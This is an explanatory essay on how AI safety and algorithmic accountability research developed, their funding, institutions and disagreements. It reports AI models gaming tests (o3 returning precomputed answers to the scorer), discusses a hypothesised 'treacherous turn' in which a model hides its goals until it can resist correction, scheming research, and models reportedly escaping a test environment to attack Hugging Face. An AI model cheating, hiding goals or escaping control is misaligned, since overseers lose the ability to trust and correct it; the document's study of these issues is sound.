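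Mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system will meet a written requirement if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. But those assumptions may be false, or the requirement may be wrong, and no one can prove that a requirement matches what people want but have not written down.

The last premise is that engineers might no longer be able to correct a bad specification later, as they usually do. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn". While a system with badly specified goals is weak, it does best by behaving as its makers want, because they would otherwise change it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to overcome them, it no longer has that reason to behave well. If so, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of how a much more capable system would act. This is the most worrying part of the argument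 and the hardest to test, since a well-designed system and a badly designed one that was hiding its goals would look the same until it was too late to correct the second.

Many AI researchers doubted that any machine would become so capable, or that it would happen quickly. Bostrom had suggested in a 2003 paper that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, though it still wanted more research. The argument does not strictly depend on an explosion, but slow progress would give engineers more chances to notice and fix mistakes.

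Russell and colleagues replied that the probability only has to be non-negligible to justify some research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison is a fair argument for modest spending, but it is less helpful in deciding how much to spend, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down.

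### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, held a meeting in San Juan for the people making this argument and some of those building AI. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the organising committee. The organisers barred journalists and forbade anyone to share a speaker's remarks without permission. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky sat on its panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg.

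The participants also had one session on economics and one on law. One question for the lawyers was who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong. Accountability researchers had been asking much the same question in Montreal a month earlier. The caption of the San Juan group photograph names neither of the Montreal organisers and none of the speakers Cathy O'Neil described in her blog post.

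An open letter followed. On 11 January, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. The letter, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) page, has since gathered 11,251 signatures. The signatories include LeCun and two other leading figures in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

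The letter was easy to sign because it called for AI systems that "do what we want them to do" and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but did not mention extinction or loss of control. The signatures therefore show that safety had become a respectable research topic, not that thousands of people agreed with Bostrom. The attached agenda, which Russell and colleagues later published as their article, covered a wide range of dangers. Its short-term priorities included privacy, autonomous weapons, legal liability, and the possibility that automation would widen inequality "along lines of race, class, and gender". Machines that resist shutdown were among its long-term priorities.

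### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The agenda still gave machine learning researchers little practical work to do. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) tried to change that. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in San Juan. They wrote about "accidents", which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design. They thought talk of superintelligence could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and placed MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a separate "futurist community" that had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

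Much of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The paper illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker | The reward covers the cleaning and ignores everything else |
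| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | The reward has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | People know what they want but can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try mopping an electrical socket | The robot learns by making a dangerous mistake |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | The robot meets conditions its training did not cover |

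The first two rows are Bostrom's concern about badly specified goals, restated without assuming a very intelligent machine. Each problem came with possible solutions and an experiment a graduate student could run.

Designers could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but they could never list everything in an office that a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the room. They would subtract from the reward the distance *d*(*s*, *s*₀) between the room's current state *s* and its starting state *s*₀. This fails because the robot would then try to stop anyone else from changing the room.

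A better version compares *s* with the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The designers must also decide how to measure the distance between the two states, and whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing. The paper left these questions open. It proposed a test in which a program moves a block through a room full of vases, placed differently each time, to see whether it learns to avoid them without being told.

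Researchers could study oversight in a similar way, by showing a program its reward in only 10% of practice runs and checking whether it learned nearly as fast as one that always saw it. The test would reproduce a serious problem on a small scale, since people will have time to judge only a fraction of what a busy AI system does.

Several of these problems already affected ordinary products. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them even more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which adverts are useful. Speech recognition trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident, as some of the paper's authors had seen in their own work. A medical program with the same fault could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no doctor checks it.

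The courts had further examples that the paper did not use. Broward County used a parole score before trial, a change of conditions much like the robot's move from factory to office, and new arrests were only a stand-in for the crimes that judges cared about. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness among related problems and expected a "fruitful intersection" with their own. But they wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential for harm. COMPAS, thescoring system ProPublica had examined in *Machine Bias* the month before, only made recommendations.

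Their five categories were still in use eight years later in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which also noted that a newer survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on whole social systems.

### The first university centre and company teams

In August 2016 Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He and his colleagues wanted machines that learn what people value by watching and working with them, instead of pursuing a fixed goal. Their 2016 paper "The Off-Switch Game" applies this idea to the coffee robot.

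Suppose the robot can take an action worth *U* to its owner, but does not know whether *U* is positive or negative. If it acts at once, the expected result is E[*U*], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. It can also propose the action and let the owner decide. An owner who judges correctly will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so the expected result is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than E[*U*] or 0.

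If the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average and asking first is worth 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the owner knows something the robot does not. It loses this reason if it becomes certain of *U*, and the reason weakens if the owner often decides badly. The game is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed machine must resist shutdown, but it does not show how to build one that stays uncertain in the right way. Amodei and colleagues thought the approach promising but far from practical use.

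DeepMind and OpenAI also set up safety teams around this time. Dario Amodei moved from Google to OpenAI in 2016 and led safety work there, and Christiano joined him. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training a program from people's judgements of its behaviour, which later became important for chatbots.

DeepMind's team also released AI Safety Gridworlds that year, a set of simple simulated environments for testing several safety problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one task in which a program must reach a destination without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot undo. A method called inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer wrote as an incomplete clue to what the designer wanted, avoided side effects to some degree. These successes were modest and limited to toy environments, but researchers could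 now compare methods and see which ones failed.

### Earning the reward without doing the job

Reward hacking had the best evidence of the five problems, some of it older than the field's interest in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps those that score best, to evolve an electronic circuit that could keep time. The winning circuit acted as a radio, picking up regular signals from a nearby computer and passing them on. This satisfied the test, although the circuit could not keep time itself. The algorithm found this loophole through repeated attempts, with little or no intelligence and no intent to deceive.

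Frontier models now do this in much more elaborate ways. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. Asked to make one program run faster, o3 instead wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it said no all ten times. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in their tests.

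These results strongly support the premise that goals are hard to specify. They also show that a model can correctly describe what a person wants and still do something else, so better understanding of language does not solve the problem. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because a model can cheat on a coding test without having a lasting goal of its own or a plan to escape correction. METR's staff could also read what the model had done and repair the test.

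## Who paid for each field, and where did its researchers work?

### The first grants

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the San Juan meeting where he spoke. This was a large sum for AI safety, which had relied on a handful of private donors, but accountability researchers soon received more. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that an ethics initiative at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022.

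The balance then changed because of a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, which began a programme on AI risk in 2016. It had been started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation's grants to the field came to $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Effective altruists look for large problems where extra money would make a difference, and many of them thought AI risk was a good choice because it was a possible catastrophe that hardly anyone was studying.

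Older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur paid for much of the accountability work outside universities, usually in smaller amounts. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, the year after her exit from Google. DAIR started with about a third of the money Musk had given the Future of Life Institute.

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Main donors | Period |
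|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Elon Musk | 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk | $330 million | Moskovitz and Tuna | By 2023 |
| MIT and Harvard ethics initiative | $26 million | Luminate, Reid Hoffman, Knight, Hewlett | 2017–2022 |
| DAIR | $3.7 million | MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society, Rockefeller | From 2021 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | At least $1.9 million | Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan, Mozilla | By 2023 |
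| Georgetown institute for ethical technology | $30 million | Knight | Announced 2023 |

The four accountability grants in the table total about $62 million, less than a fifth of Open Philanthropy's total. The table includes only the best-known accountability grants, so the true gap was smaller.

### A billion dollars a year

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

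The foundation also makes grants quickly. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its staff hurry because they think AI may transform society within a few years, and because they expect new donors and want organisations to be ready for them.

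The nearest equivalent on the accountability side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2025 that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years. The coalition's shared fund made its first round of grants in May 2026. The total in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million set aside for a later open call, so only $8 million, a twentieth of Resolution's grant, went out at once, to 12 organisations. AI Now and DAIR were among ten that received $500,000 each. Data & Society is leading a $3 million project that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

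### Why the totals are hard to compare

Coefficient's billion dollars is one foundation's commitments in one year, for technical safety, security and building up the field. Humanity AI's $500 million comes from ten foundations over five years, an average of $100 million a year, and its five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Some of it will go to protecting artists' copyright or helping schools use AI well, which few people would call accountability research. The total also includes grants the ten foundations make separately in line with the coalition's aims. Several of them were already funding such work, so it is hard to say how much of the money is new.

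Even totals for the same foundation differ. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, written soon after the foundation changed its name, puts Coefficient's funding for groups "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million. The lower number probably leaves out grants that the foundation had not yet published or had categorized differently. Commitments also exceed what has been paid so far. The research group Epoch AI, for example, will receive its latest $68 million over three years.

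Funding labels can also be misleading. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that donors had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to "ethical A.I.", but it discussed that work together with "technology for good", which includes helping charities use AI. A programme that applies machine learning to climate forecasts may be worth funding without making any algorithm more accountable.

Public funding is even harder to total. The US National Science Foundation and Amazon jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, which left safety groups more dependent on private donors.

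Company spending is probably the largest gap in the accounts, because developers rarely publish what their ethics and safety teams cost. It is also hard to decide what counts as safety funding. Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others promised OpenAI $1 billion when they launched it as a non-profit in 2015. Safety donors still disagree about whether funding the careful development of advanced AI makes people safer or mainly speeds up a dangerous race.

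None of these problems is big enough to reverse the comparison. One safety donor expects to commit about ten times as much this year as the accountability coalition plans to spend in an average year.

### Law, social science and a shared conference

The Ford Foundation had spent decades on poverty and injustice before it took up AI, and the first Humanity AI grants have a similar focus. They fund the Center for Democracy and Technology to press for civil liberties, and the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI. Half a million dollars can employ a few people for a year or two, but it doesn't buy much computing time. This helps explain why independent accountability groups have mostly done policy research, reporting and organising, and rarely studied the inner workings of large models.

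Most academic work on algorithmic accountability came from universities, where researchers could build careers in established disciplines. The FAccT conference brought those disciplines together. Laufer and colleagues classed 61.3% of its papers from 2018 to 2021 as science and engineering, 29.7% as humanities, social science or arts, and 9.9% as law, with some papers in more than one group. About a third used qualitative methods such as interviews, and fewer than a fifth used quantitative empirical methods such as randomised experiments.

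Members who answered the survey gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 when asked how reviewers' varied backgrounds had affected the quality of peer review. One complained about people who read a handful of papers outside their expertise and then think they can produce new scholarship. A common suggestion was to have separate tracks with specialist reviewers, though that would reduce the mixing of disciplines that members valued.

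### A field outside the universities

Safety researchers could not rely on established departments in the same way. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". There were few courses and no recognised qualifications, so donors had to choose whom to fund without the usual evidence of ability.

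According to Campos and Schiff, the donors instead paid for online courses, forums for sharing research without formal peer review, and training programmes. The best known programme, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. A talk summary from Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists four places where the researchers observed this.

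The AI safety community offers career advice and web forums, so a student who is worried about AI can find like-minded people, read what they recommend, and get help choosing a job. It also makes forecasts, which members use to judge which projects are urgent. If very capable AI may arrive in three years, for example, some projects can't wait, and Coefficient has a team that plans specifically for that possibility. The community also does safety research and runs prize competitions that reward outsiders for working on questions it considers important.

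These activities reinforce one another. A student may change careers because of a forecast, then write a paper that other forecasters use. Members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations and bring the community's assumptions with them. The community survived the 2022 bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had just begun to give it large sums.

Accountability researchers also share values, including political ones, and trade ideas with friends. But a legal scholar who publishes at FAccT also has to satisfy other legal scholars, many of whom don't care about the conference. A safety researcher whose training, salary and readers all come from the same community has less contact with people who might think the whole approach is mistaken.

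### The argument over insularity

According to Transformer, AI safety funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, mostly around San Francisco and London, and colleagues are often also friends or partners. Transformer warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. Drawing on Ahmed's study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly points to the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation and to the danger of a monoculture.

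Transformer's examples partly support the complaint. Language-processing researchers say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, keep rediscovering existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this work is popular largely because Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them like it.

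The more serious criticism is that researchers who already expect AI to go rogue may see signs of it too readily. A 2025 paper argued this by comparing studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with research some 50 years ago on teaching language to apes, where researchers had been too quick to see signs of language. It noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers on scheming. It also took the danger itself seriously, and called for stricter standards for that reason.

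Safety researchers reply that they have to work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and tired reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers also save time by working with people they already know, because nobody has to vet them.

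Another defence of working with AI companies is that it gives researchers access to models. Developers keep their best models closed, and by 2025 training one took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's budget. Many researchers therefore feel they have to work at a company or be on good terms with one. But some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

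Speed is a good reason to post results online before a journal has accepted them, as most machine learning researchers now do, but it doesn't justify seeking criticism mainly from acquaintances. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided mainstream venues, one answer was that they were too busy, and the others were that they didn't know how to write such papers and that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

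*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their claims. This would take some time, but much less than publishing in a journal. It would not help where the important material is a company's unreleased model.

Funders also support publications that report on these disputes. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy discloses support from Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Transformer still published its criticism, so grant recipients do not always agree with their funders.

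### What technology companies paid for

Accountability researchers, too, often had financial ties to the firms they studied. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined tenure-track computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or AI's effects on society since 2015, they had enough information to judge the funding of 33. Large technology companies had directly funded 19 of those 33, or 58%. When they also counted support during graduate study and past jobs, including internships and consulting, 32 of the 33 had some financial tie to such companies.

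Large technology companies funded ethics authors at about the same rate as AI researchers in general, so these figures don't show that the companies singled out their critics. Among all the AI researchers in the same four departments whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (again 58%) had received money directly from a large technology company. The study also counted anyone with even one ethics paper as an ethics author, and it covered only computer scientists at four wealthy universities, leaving out the lawyers and social scientists who shaped much of the field.

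Companies also backed events. Google sponsored FAccT in each of its first three years, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two of them. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a large technology company. The remaining workshop's organisers included four heads of AI at big banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for much sound science while steering money away from research on the health effects of smoking. That strategy became public only when lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their documents. They say they cannot prove that technology firms intended to influence academics, and no comparable record exists for those firms. But they think money can shift a field without any such intent, because researchers who need grants will tend to propose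 projects that a company would like. Google did tell its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive subjects, according to leaked documents.

There is little direct evidence from computing about how corporate funding affects research. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) notes that research on the harm done by conference sponsors comes mainly from medicine and public health. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites Young and colleagues' argument that corporate influence created conflicts of interest in FAccT's peer review. It also cites a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more than others. The FAccT papers on accountability mostly proposed tools that companies could adopt themselves, and companies might prefer to fund that kind of work. But engineers started the conference, and they might have built such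 tools without any encouragement.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article whose 17 authors wanted more evidence before governments passed strict AI rules. Five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had not disclosed their links to for-profit companies.

In 2021, after the controversy over Gebru's exit from Google, FAccT's organisers paused the company's sponsorship and promised to review their policy, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. They could do this because the Association for Computing Machinery also backed the conference.

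### Companies, evaluators and donors

In AI safety, people often moved between the companies, the groups that test their models and the foundations that pay for the tests. The ties go back to the beginning, when Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Paul Christiano's career shows how closely the field's institutions are tied. He led safety work at OpenAI, then left to found the Alignment Research Center, where the model-testing group METR began. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. METR has hired from both frontier developers and Coefficient. Transformer's sources said that people generally handle these ties in good faith. Testing a frontier model takes people who know how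 companies build one, so it is hard to see who else could do the work. But an evaluator may find it awkward to publish a damning report on former colleagues.

The most disputed tie is a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI. Critics within the movement say it helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated the technology they feared. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety-minded people more say in its plans. Campos and Schiff use the case to show why such arguments rarely end. Both sides are comparing what happened with what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

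Researchers inside the companies gained access to models but lost some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mostly for how they would look. He said people stopped proposing projects they did not expect to be approved. This is one anonymous person's account, but it resembles what the leaked documents showed about Google.

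### The teams that companies closed

An in-house team also exists only as long as executives want it. In November 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Musk dismissed almost all of its machine learning ethics team, which had studied bias in the company's own algorithms. Seven years earlier, he had helped pay for the start of AI safety research. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a much larger round of job cuts. It kept a separate office that wrote its rules on responsible AI, but lost the people who helped product designers apply them.

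Safety teams were no more secure. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, its team for working out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team, left and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". OpenAI later closed its AGI Readiness team. In early 2026 it moved the seven members of its mission alignment team to other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company merged its safety and research departments that July.

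People who left OpenAI's safety teams could often move to another AI developer. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that the alignment lead John Schulman moved to Anthropic, which safety staff who left OpenAI earlier had founded. The safety lead Lilian Weng joined Thinking Machines, another AI start-up. Gebru, by contrast, had to build an institute on foundation grants.

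The most recent case is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The breakup reportedly happened at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI denied breaking up the team. In Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the company says that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all report to the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and now understands that the only change was that the team's head left that post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its own article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

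A company can have good reasons to spread such work across its teams. The Next Web points out that a central team may file warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers can fix problems as they find them. But those specialists may also answer to managers who want to release the product. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone there could still delay a model, though the company has not said who made the decision.

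## Is the dispute really about near-term and long-term risk?

### Presentists and futurists

In the late 2010s, people usually explained the split between the two movements as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Presentists wanted to focus attention on AI that already existed or could exist within a few years, and futurists on AI that might equal or exceed human thinking. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh drew nearly the same line in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They described two seemingly separate communities, one working on immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, the other on less certain ones such as AI with broad superhuman abilities.

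None of them liked the division they described. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as unconnected. Baum hoped everyone who cared about AI's effects on society would work together to change the norms of AI research, support safer designs, and back policies that covered both near-term and long-term AI.

The futurists' argument never depended much on when superintelligence would arrive. Baum (2016) wrote that they accepted superintelligent machines might be "decades or centuries away" but wanted action anyway because the catastrophe would be so large. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni overlooked this in 2016, when he answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had not claimed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*,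 use this exchange to show how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mislead people. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

### Four scales instead of one

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that authors often defined "near-term" by one standard and "long-term" by another. For example, a 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage used "near-term" for issues that society already faced and "long-term" for issues that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced. An issue can easily fit both definitions. Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate scales. Automated surveillance, in which software picks people out of camera footage, falls at both ends of each scale.

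| Scale | What it measures | Surveillance at the low end | Surveillance at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI is | Software that matches a face to a photograph | A system that follows everyone and infers what they are planning |
| Impacts | How far into the future the effects reach | Police stop the wrong person this afternoon | People born decades from now have never known an anonymous protest |
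| Certainty | How well people understand the issue | Mistaken matches, which an auditor can count | Whether constant watching could make a government impossible to remove |
| Extremity | How large the harm could be | One person's night in a cell | A whole population's loss of political freedom |

The worry that today's face-matching software will entrench a dictatorship is at the low end for capabilities and near the high end for the other three, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes it. Prunkl and Whittlestone place most of their own work on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they think people had neglected because of the binary. They ask, for example, whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could lead to irreversible inequalities.

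They acknowledge that the scales are not independent. A researcher who looks for the largest possible harms usually has to accept more speculation, and this tension probably did much to produce the two clusters. So the old labels mark a real difference, if loosely.

### When the long term is a few years away

By 2026 the labels had another problem, because safety funders such as Coefficient Giving thought AI might transform society within a few years. If they are right, the "long-term" risks could arrive before a defendant who begins a long sentence today leaves prison. Some of the behaviour that worried safety researchers has already occurred outside the laboratory, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

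Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (*Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024) had already objected that both labels were inaccurate, because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and failures of control might do serious harm within a decade. The labels can also be insulting, since "near-term" hints at short-sightedness and "long-term" lets people credit themselves with foresight.

Short forecasts also weaken one of the moral disagreements. Giving little weight to future generations is a reason to ignore a danger two centuries away, but not a danger to people alive today. However, short forecasts rule out a compromise. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that people who expect slow progress can plan to solve today's problems before dealing with more advanced AI. If advanced AI is only three years away, both kinds of work need staff and political attention at the same time, so the two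 sides may compete more.

### What they would still disagree about

Most of the dispute would remain even if both sides agreed on when the risks would arise. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

Much of the dispute is about how capable people expect AI to become. Some accountability researchers saw the progress of language models as hype, and one dismissive nickname for the models was "spicy autocorrect". According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complained that this view ignored the possibility of building autonomous agents on top of the models. Companies have since built such agents, and the nickname now looks wrong. But people who accept that an agent can work alone may still reasonably doubt that one will become impossible to stop.

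Researchers in the two fields also read the same evidence differently. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether the failures of present systems are small-scale previews of later alignment problems. Both sides would agree that o3 cheated on its coding tests, but a safety researcher could see an early case of a machine pursuing the wrong goal, which would become more dangerous in a more capable system. An accountability researcher could see a defective product and ask why the company had released it.

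Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, had a more basic doubt about whether anyone could yet work productively on the risks of advanced AI. In 2015 he compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where no one had even set foot. His objection was fair when there were no systems to experiment on, but it is much weaker now that researchers can watch a model exploit its tests and try to stop it from doing so.

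Another question is how to weigh an unlikely catastrophe against a certain harm. If AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected toll is about eight million deaths, more than almost any present harm from algorithms. Many researchers would put the chance higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

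A critic can doubt the probability in this calculation, because there is no record of past cases to derive it from, and multiplying a guess by eight billion does not make it more reliable. A critic can also accept the probability but reject the multiplication. Someone who believes that help should go first to the people who are worst off has a reason to work on injustice whatever the odds of extinction. Evidence about AI could at least narrow the range of plausible probabilities, but no experiment would settle the disagreement about who should be helped first.

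The two sides also look for the danger in different places. A better model would solve the problem of a model that sends false reports to avoid being corrected, but it would make things worse when a company sells accurate face-matching software to a police force that uses it to track protesters. Accountability researchers therefore tend to start with the firm, and they are suspicious when firms talk about extinction. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk can make a company's product sound powerful, attract staff and investors, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. A company could gain all of this from a warning and the warning could still be correct.

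Safety researchers are more inclined to see developers as caught in a race between companies and countries that no single firm can leave, while accountability researchers think developers have real choices and should answer for them. But both groups generally think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, and both fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to undo.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

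Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups support the same policies without having to agree on the reasons. They borrowed this idea, called an "incompletely theorized agreement", from constitutional law. It suits people who share an urgent practical problem but cannot soon settle their underlying dispute. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent.

Accountability and safety researchers could both support a law limiting surveillance, though for different reasons. Accountability researchers might want to protect the people that police and employers watch today, while safety researchers might fear "value lock-in", in which one generation gains the technology to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI, measures against AI-made disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

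Stix and Maas argue from history that a field has more influence when it is united. In 2003 a public quarrel between two nanotechnology researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the subject to a caricature. The scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and kept in contact with Soviet colleagues, which helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose only a handful, and governments may have had their own reasons for signing a treaty.

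They acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It could also cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst of all, the two sides might agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything.

Sometimes people's reasons for wanting a policy also determine what it should look like. A government that let only a few companies train the most capable models might slow a dangerous race, but it would also concentrate power in those companies, which is what many accountability researchers most want to prevent.

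### Catastrophe by accumulation

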